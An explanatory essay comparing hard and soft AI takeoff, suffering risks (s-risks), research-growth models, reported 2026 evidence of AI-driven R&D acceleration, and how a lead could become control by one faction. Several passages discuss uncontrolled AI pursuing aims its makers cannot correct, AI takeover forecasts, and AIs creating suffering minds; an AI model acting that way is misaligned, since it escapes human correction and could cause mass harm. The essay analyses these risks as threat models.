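# A sudden intelligence explosion or a gradual world of many AI factions: how the transitions differ and what suffering each risks

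## The two scenarios and what counts as a suffering risk

Writers on AI safety use *takeoff* to mean the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far beyond human ability. The literature mostly describes two versions of it.

In a *hard takeoff*, one project builds a system that is good at AI research and has it design a better successor, which designs a better one in turn. Within days or months the system is so far ahead that the rest of the world cannot respond in time. Whoever directs it (or the system itself, if nobody does) then decides what happens on Earth and perhaps well beyond. In a *soft takeoff*, the same progress takes years or decades. Many companies and states build AI systems of similar strength and trade and compete with each other. Society changes along with the technology, and no one gains control of the whole world.

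The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about a dispute between two AI researchers, contrasts how much warning each transition gives. A sudden transition gives little. A gradual one leaves time to test systems slightly less capable than humans and to win government support, but ordinary political and economic competition then decides most of the outcome.

Some researchers fear that either transition could lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. They call this danger a *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*. After a sudden intelligence explosion, a sole ruler might have no regard for the minds it creates, while in a gradual transition, rival factions might threaten one another with atrocities.

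### Four questions inside one contrast

The usual contrast between the two scenarios combines four questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps or is continuous, how many *factions* hold power afterwards, and whether humans control the AI. A faction is a group or system that controls powerful AI and pursues its own aims, such as a state, a company or an AI. An *intelligence explosion*, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI, does not determine the answer to any of these questions. It can be fast or slow, and it need not leave a single faction in power.

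People most often confuse duration with continuity, largely because of the word "slow". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" for a transition without jumps. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that such a transition could well take less time than a jumpy one, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout. In a jumpy takeoff, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. A commenter on the essay gives an example in which scaling alone produces superintelligence at 10^34 computing operations, and AI first becomes transformative at 3 × 10^33. Progress is continuous in this example, yet the two milestones might be only a year apart.

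How long a transition takes also depends on what is measured. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually as a technology but has no major effect on economic output until it is about to become transformative, so the change would look sudden in GDP.

Outcomes differ in how many factions hold power. At one extreme is a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. An AI, a government or a binding agreement could fill that role. At the other extreme is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several factions hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. A faction has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead is large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2014) suspected that the right question was whether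 a few developers of the first self-improving system or society as a whole would control what happens. Roughly a decade later, another commenter on the "slow takeoff" essay proposed the same question, arguing that most reasons for caring about speed are really reasons for caring about concentrated power.

Human control is a separate issue from speed. *Uncontrolled AI* pursues aims its makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Tomasik prefers "controlled" and "uncontrolled" to labels such as "friendly" because "controlled" does not imply that the controller is good. An AI that faithfully serves cruel people counts as controlled. A slow takeoff does not guarantee control either. He expects many uncontrolled takeoffs to happen "softly though inexorably", with machines first becoming trading partners, then putting people out of business, then gathering political power.

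The answers combine in many ways, as these paths show.

| Path | Duration | Jump? | Who holds power afterwards | Do humans control the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system improves itself past everyone | Days to months | Yes | One AI, or its makers | Only if its makers got its aims right |
| Many projects advance together | Years | No | Several factions | May differ between factions |
| One project wins a long race | Years | No | One project | Possibly |
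| Very fast digital minds reach all the leading groups at about the same time | Months | No | Several factions | Possibly |
| A state wins an AI war and its military AIs keep power | Decades | No | A singleton | Lost by degrees |
| Digital assistants found a world government to prevent wars | About a century | No | A singleton by agreement | Indirectly, through goals learned from their owners |

The top three rows follow Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, which attributes them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo respectively. The others adapt arguments and invented histories from Tomasik, who expected most of the details to be wrong. Some rows are less stable than others. Issawiki calls a single winner without a jump "a little weird", since a project that dominant could probably produce a jump soon afterwards. The four answers are therefore correlated,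 but evidence that progress is fast is still not evidence that one party will win.

### Where the contrast came from

The statistician I. J. Good made the founding argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out that condition. Good's argument leaves open how long the explosion would last and how many machines would take part in it.

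Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated those gaps in 2008. The institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for the sudden leap. Hanson accepted that an economy run on AI would grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one AI system could outgrow the rest of the world. He later compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming, knows that it involves iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging himself an industry and commanding the town to bow before it.

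Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three speeds of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments, and the guide's writer did not think the argument held.

In 2018 Christiano defined "slow takeoff" in economic terms, as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked how unusual it would be for growth not to fit that pattern. In estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, he found only two apparent cases where output doubled without first completing a doubling that took up to four times as long. Both ended by 3000 BC, and the older one rests on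 sparse records. The vocabulary had drifted by then. People who followed the debate remember Christiano's slow takeoff as lasting anywhere from a year and a half to ten years, which Bostrom would have called "moderate".

Tomasik wrote his essay partly before Bostrom's book appeared and partly in reply to it. He had found no detailed analysis of what people who care most about preventing suffering should want from advanced AI, and he asked whether an uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than one with human-inspired values. His timeline now looks outdated (his median guess for human-level AI was about 90 years away), but the question doesn't depend on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the world would have to settle many issues, including norms and laws on the rights of digital beings, far faster than its institutions were designed to work.

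### What counts as a suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term "suffering risk" (s-risk) only for risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever occurred on Earth. Farms and slaughterhouses kill about 70 billion land animals a year, but this does not meet the definition. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, explicitly excludes it because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

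The concept of a suffering risk grew out of Bostrom's classification of risks by scope and severity. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, and human extinction is global and terminal. Bostrom's chart also included a "hellish" severity, worse than terminal, but he gave no concrete example of it. Sotala and Gloor fill this gap by arguing that if some fates are worse than death for a person, some may be worse than extinction for a civilisation.

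They distinguish three outcomes:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some point suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, lives made up mostly of suffering at some point outnumber lives made up mostly of happiness.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones even when one counts everybody who will ever live.

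A future can contain suffering on the scale of an s-risk without being a net suffering outcome. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of them were in agony, nearly everyone would still be fine, so this would not be a net suffering outcome. But 10^19 minds would be suffering, as many as the animals that farming would kill in about 140 million years at the present rate. Because a net suffering outcome depends on the share of minds that suffer, a small colony where most minds suffer could qualify while falling far short of an s-risk. The pan-generational kind also requires that things never improve enough to redress the balance, which is why writers on s-risks worry so much about *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can any longer change the aims or institutions in force.

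Baumann sorts s-risks by cause instead. *Incidental* s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of something else. For example, an AI might run vast numbers of simulations of sentient minds to learn human psychology. *Agential* s-risks arise when someone wants to cause harm, as when one side in an escalating war tries to make the other suffer as much as possible. *Natural* s-risks arise without any powerful agent. The hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth might be common on many planets. Natural s-risks worry him least, because nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If people carried wildlife to other planets, he would count the resulting suffering as incidental. He also warns that his examples may cover only a small share of the possibilities.

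A *suffering subroutine* is a component or worker process that can itself suffer, inside a larger AI system. A *near miss* is an AI whose values are almost right, but with an error that makes the outcome worse than if the AI had unrelated aims.

### Can digital minds suffer, and how many would there be?

Most of these scenarios depend on two premises, the first of which is that digital minds could suffer. Pain steers behaviour and seems to have evolved widely among animals, so Sotala and Gloor suggest that something like it may be the simplest way to do this. An AI that builds robots or software workers might then give them something like pain, if that made them work best.

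The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the premise that digital minds could suffer as philosophically controversial. Some critics hold that a digital system would feel nothing because it would lack the dense connections of a human brain. Tomasik finds it chauvinistic to deny moral standing on such grounds to an agent far more intelligent than oneself. In 2016, the philosopher Susan Schneider raised the possibility that a superintelligence might not be conscious, because consciousness in humans goes with new tasks that demand attention. An AI that had mastered everything might run without it, like a driver on a familiar road. Tomasik is somewhat sympathetic, since he thinks most of what goes on in an AI's factories might be quite mechanical once they are built. And if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger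 has proposed, an indifferent AI would be less likely to create suffering by accident. These doubts don't rule out the premise, but they leave the number of suffering minds uncertain by a huge factor.

The second premise is that the number of minds could be enormous. Besides the figure of 10^25 minds per star, Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Tomasik expects almost any advanced AI to spread into space, but he thinks large-scale simulations would have to be coarse, because simulating a planet in full physical detail might take a computer at least as big as the planet.

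A large population wouldn't necessarily be miserable, either. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its members' lives worth living, though by 2005 he allowed that competition might eliminate everything worth caring about. Carl Shulman pointed out in 2012 that if some civilisations devote resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, even a weak bias towards kindness could tip the total towards happiness. That is a reasonable argument against expecting suffering to outweigh happiness, but a much weaker one against expecting astronomical suffering, which can exist alongside any amount of happiness.

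### Why rival ethical views agree, up to a point

A person can want to avoid such outcomes without thinking that suffering matters more than everything else. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically, would count 10^20 miserable lives as being as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. According to Sotala and Gloor, they might accept astronomical or even net suffering if it made greater happiness possible, but would always want to avoid pan-generational net suffering. On a rights-based view, a mind in agony with no means of escape has lost any meaningful autonomy. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would first help those suffering most. Others think it is important to make people happy but not to create additional happy people, so for them countless happy lives cannot compensate for the creation of miserable ones. Some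 also believe that no amount of happiness makes up for torture.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that preventing severe suffering is a comparatively safe priority for people unsure which view is right. Moral theories differ on what makes a future good, but most of them imply that severe suffering makes it bad.

The agreement on preventing s-risks ends when doing so would mean sacrificing other goals. The Center thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, so people who expect the future to be very good have reason to guard against extinction first. They can also argue that survivors would have time to reflect and correct their moral mistakes. The Center replies that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values no longer shape what happens, so such reflection would change nothing. To avoid having to choose, Sotala and Gloor propose that both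 camps look for work that lowers one risk without raising the other.

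## How AI that improves AI could produce an explosion

AI systems already help build better AI systems. This can produce an explosion only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. The debate over takeoff speed is largely about which effect is bigger.

### Two equations and their critics

Tomasik wrote the intuitive case for an explosion as two equations. Let I stand for the intelligence of AI systems. While humans do the engineering, their ability stays at roughly some constant level c, so

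dI/dt = c

and intelligence rises in a straight line. Once AI systems design their own successors, the engineers' ability is I itself, so

dI/dt = kI

for some constant k. Intelligence then grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every year.

He doubted the switch from one equation to the other. Human engineers already understand the source code of the AI they work on, so he saw nothing special about an AI becoming able to read its own. He also thought it should be easier to improve something far less intelligent than yourself than something just as intelligent. By that reasoning, AI should improve fastest while it is still far less intelligent than its makers, much as a company that trails the market leader can copy designs the leader had to invent. The constants in the equations also matter. If two AIs start at 10 points, and one gains 10 points a year while the other grows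 continuously at 10 per cent a year, the second takes about 36 years to catch up.

Tomasik's deeper doubt was whether twice the intelligence would produce twice the progress. Hanson had given some counterexamples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores rose for a century without accelerating. For decades computers made engineers far more capable, yet chips did not improve any faster, because they had also become harder to design. Tomasik added that large teams lose time to coordination, and he cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become the bottleneck.

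Tomasik took two arguments on the other side more seriously. Digital minds could think much faster than people, so progress that was slow in their subjective time would still be very fast in calendar time. There could also be a great many of them. He suspected that AI research would go at least 10 times as fast with 10 to 50 times the funding, and a large population of digital researchers might have a similar effect. Hanson expected faster minds to cause a one-time jump in economic output, without necessarily raising the growth rate permanently.

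### When each gain pays for the next

Economists' models of research make the difference between a single jump and a rising growth rate precise. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. A standard assumption is

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and λ falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

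Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or fades then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, because each gain in efficiency adds more to research than the harder problems take away, and it fades if r is below 1. Tomasik's exponential equation is the case r = 1, where the percentage growth rate stays constant. His straight line is the case where human effort stays fixed and β = 1, so neither describes a growth rate that keeps rising.

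Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and β is 0.5. Each later doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | About 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 93% | About 3 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months |
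| 0.8 | 107% | About 11 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings make the software roughly a thousand times as efficient. At r = 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20.5 months, so it must stop holding before then, as software approaches whatever the physical limit is.

Takeoff could still be fast with r below 1. If automating research suddenly cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take 14 months, even though growth would be slowing throughout. Hanson's one-time jump, if big enough, could feel like an explosion to everyone living through it.

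In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r will be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, which is just on the explosive side, but they allow for values from 0.4 to 3.6. In the example above, ten doublings would take 15 years at the lowest value and 10 months at the highest. They give about a 60 per cent chance that AI doing its own software research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

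### Chips, experiments and data

The formula allows the number of AI researchers to grow while the stock of chips stays fixed. The usual objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which also need chips because many of them involve training a model to see whether an idea works. A million extra researchers might end up waiting for the same chips. If half of a project's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, making everything else 23 times faster would make the whole project 1.9 times faster, and making everything else instantaneous would only double its speed.

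A 23-fold speed-up in coding is plausible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In an analysis by Thomas Kwa, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that if code and other research work substitute poorly for each other, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers have moved their time to the other work that holds them up. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, the analysis still puts an individual researcher's gain from coding agents alone above a factor of two.

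Better judgement about which experiments to run would let researchers learn more from a fixed supply of chips. But they would still need a very large training run to test an idea whose benefits appear only at that scale.

In a test published in July 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared AI agents with human researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing beyond random noise, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. At best, AI was cheaper than human researchers on budgets of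 up to $3,300. The test was hard because the models started from the 78th record, when volunteers had already found most of the easy gains and new ideas were scarce.

More copies may not make up for that. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam argues that agents working in parallel finish many jobs sooner but add little on the hardest problems. This would mean a low λ in the formula. Data could also run short. In mathematics and coding, AI can generate its own practice problems and keep the solutions that pass, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn efficiently from few examples.

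According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above zero, which people who believe in an explosion also accept. It is much harder to tell from the same data whether β is larger than λ, because spending, staff and AI assistance have all grown together.

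### The acceleration of 2026

METR got the closest look at the loop in operation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

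The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark questions are, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

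METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. New data, a wave of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not account for how long it has lasted. METR guessed that AI's help with the research now produces about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would put AI's contribution at roughly 1.7 times the old pace.

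Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. The public version still includes estimates from employees using the best internal model, who put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These were quick answers to informal polls, and METR gave them little weight.

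There are also reasons to think the figure of 1.9 flatters the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two that METR itself raised: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which is Tomasik's point about the market leader applied to a real company. He also cites work by Imas and Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. (METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company's spending includes much else.)

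Besides, progress has sped up before because of a change of method, which can evidently raise the pace once without starting a loop. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best models' scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for.

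METR's assessment is strong evidence that progress at one leading company has sped up, and decent evidence that AI is now the main reason. It is much weaker evidence about r. Bringing AI into research would raise the pace at first whether r was 0.8 or 2, and only later would the pace keep climbing if r was 2 or sag if it was 0.8. METR looked for obstacles and saw no significant limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

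OpenAI has since published a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It tracks how well each base model predicts OpenAI code it has not seen. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. The improvement accelerated steeply in 2026.

The curve looks so steep partly because progress in the preceding years was slow. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI was getting most of its progress from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Zvi doubts it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, although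 AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Another leading company sped up in the same year, but an outside assessment attributes most of that company's gain to AI.

### How much of the research can AI do alone?

The formula with r assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. Naam based his case against an imminent explosion largely on that gap. In September, his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. His evidence included OpenAI's records of real research tasks, in which the company's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's figures showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of its research and development tasks, but completing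 none of them autonomously.

By November he had data from Google too. After he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the length of task that AI completes alone 80 per cent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The gap was also growing, since the real tasks that AI could complete had lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Some of the gap was to be expected, though a good deal remains unexplained, because METR measures its benchmark tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist doing familiar work can be up to ten times quicker.

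Naam's figures and METR's are compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that needs correcting every quarter of an hour could still double a team's output if it works quickly and there are many copies of it. But it can't run the loop by itself, and as long as people set the direction, the supply of skilled people limits how fast research effort can grow. One premise of Naam's September estimate is now outdated. He saw no sign then that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's report and OpenAI's prediction scores both appeared two months later.

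### The November forecasts

Christiano, who once gave "slow takeoff" its best-known definition, now expects things to move quickly. In the first of three November lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or set of past cases to derive it from. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel summarised his forecast as a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

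His argument draws on mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than the field had in the previous decade. In the second lecture he asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning messier and more dependent on computing power, but said it also attracts far more money and attention. Pachocki makes the same comparison and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He concedes that machine learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

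The comparison between mathematics and machine learning is suggestive, but the fields differ in how ideas are tested, which is what the bottleneck argument is about. A proof can be checked without training a model, but an idea about how to train a frontier model may look right on paper and fail at scale, and testing it takes chips. An AI that needed fewer trials per discovery would reduce this difference a little.

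The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that the group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

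METR's report was the largest single influence on the group's new forecast, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 than 1.9, the group loses much of its reason for the revision. The group also revised its forecast in the opposite direction within the past year. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it expected smaller gains from AI assistance before that point. METR now reports that those gains are large.

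A broader group of experts makes the weaker claim that an explosion is possible. In a 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to one.

### How the early objections have fared

Tomasik replied to six arguments for a hard takeoff that he drew from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a decade of evidence now bears on most of them.

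Bostrom suggested that AI might lack only one key insight. Tomasik answered that technologies almost never advance through a single insight, and that even neural networks had come in stages. Nuclear weapons were the nearest counterexample he could think of. Tomasik has mostly been right. The shift to reasoning models, perhaps the largest change of method in recent years, roughly doubled the rate of progress, far less than the leap of many orders of magnitude he was arguing against.

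Tomasik was less right about surprise, because progress can be smooth on developers' main measure while new abilities appear abruptly. Bostrom thought that a system's improvement might go unnoticed until it crossed some threshold, and Tomasik called this absurd, since developers "live and breathe performance numbers". OpenAI had followed its prediction score for years, and when a model reached about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

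Tomasik's reply to Bostrom about how AI would learn to read has held up well. Bostrom had imagined an AI that becomes able to understand text and suddenly absorbs the whole Internet. Tomasik thought that reading ability would improve gradually and that companies would feed text to much weaker systems long before any AI could read that well. Language models developed this way. GPT-2 learned from a large body of text when it could do little more than write coherent paragraphs.

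He also expected money and researchers to move into AI before it reached human level, leaving less to gain from a sudden rush at the end. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites critics who say Anthropic's spending on computing power was already growing faster than its models' capabilities. The investment boom has therefore begun early, as he predicted. The boom also pays for chips that could run large numbers of AI researchers, a consequence he didn't draw.

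Tomasik answered the argument that a project's effort is more concentrated than the world's by pointing to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. About 15 people built it over about four years, and they relied on tools that millions of others had built. The 2026 evidence compares companies with their own past and doesn't show one of them outgrowing everyone else.

Hanson's record is also mixed. He had argued that a project would need to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, and that this would be very hard for a small team. That premise has failed, because developers now get most of a model's abilities from one general process, training it to predict text, and a better predictor tends to be better at many things at once. His emphasis on size has held up better, since the leading models come from companies with enormous budgets.

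Tomasik's example of engineers whose tools improved without making chips progress faster looks weaker than it did, because better tools do seem to have sped up progress at Anthropic, if METR is right about the cause. His claim that AI should improve fastest while it is far less capable than its makers also fits the evidence poorly so far, since progress sped up as AI came closer to their level. But that claim has not been fully tested, because human researchers still guide the work.

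Tomasik replied to Bostrom's argument about self-improvement that the world economy also feeds its own growth and has never exploded, but he granted that an AI able to think 10,000 times as fast as a person, and to copy itself, might be different. Yudkowsky originally claimed, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that the leap would take weeks or even hours, and nothing measured in 2026 comes near that speed. A year of progress at about twice the old speed is consistent with both Hanson's one-time jump and the start of continuing acceleration.

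## When a lead turns into control by one actor

A company that doubles its pace of AI progress pulls away from its rivals only if they don't do the same. They may well speed up too, by using their own AI or copying the leader. Fast progress could therefore leave one faction in charge or ten of roughly equal strength.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate and rivals follow the same path some time later, the leader's advantage at any moment is

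leader's capability ÷ rivals' capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rivals. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month and rivals still trail by three months, the leader is three doublings ahead, or 8 times as capable.

But those three months are the time rivals need to copy or rediscover the leader's work, and AI could shorten that too. If rivals also do this six times as fast, they trail by only half a month and the ratio returns to 1.4. The table gives other cases, all with research six times as fast.

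| How much faster rivals copy | How far they trail | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 3 months | 8 times |
| 2 times | 6 weeks | 2.8 times |
| 3 times | 1 month | 2 times |
| 6 times | 2 weeks | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 1 week | 1.2 times |

The same reasoning applies to much larger speed-ups. If AI made everything in society happen 100 times faster, a one-year lead would be worth a century of progress at today's pace, and it would be as hard to win as a century's lead is now. But rivals' ability to copy the leader depends partly on hiring, contracts and construction, which AI will probably speed up less than research. A faster takeoff therefore seems to favour the leader, though nobody knows by how much.

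The ratio leaves out how many chips each side has. If capability means how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, a leader whose software is eight times as efficient as its rival's, but who has half as many chips, can do only four times as much work. A lead also matters less when progress slows. If the doublings get longer, as they do when r is below 1, a three-month lead gives a smaller advantage each year. Once the leader's software nears its physical limits, everyone else can catch up, unless the leader has already turned its temporary advantage into a more durable one.

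### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Rivals can't copy computing power the way they can copy an idea. The European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to gain an edge in chips, data centres, energy or talent, which would help create a multipolar world. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, these hopes may be unrealistic if building models continues to take huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

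Ideas are much harder to keep from rivals. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Engineers who change employers take what they know with them, and spies and hackers can steal the rest. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show that companies now want to hide even the details of their own acceleration.

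Selling access to a model also lets competitors copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Some companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone with enough chips run the models. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it too, but still needs the chips and may not know how to build the next model.

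A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use. The model then speeds up the company's research, and rivals can't train on its outputs. But the company loses customers to competitors, along with revenue that would have paid for more chips. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Forethought expects a US ban on selling advanced AI services abroad to cost American companies a lot of money and send some of their customers to China.

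Trade spreads hardware and profits as well as software. Suppose American AI systems can design far better robots, but most of the world's factories and skilled workers are elsewhere. The most profitable arrangement might be for the AI to teach workers in Germany to build the robots with machines they already have. If several AI companies compete for a German firm's contract, the firm may keep most of the profit. The new robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

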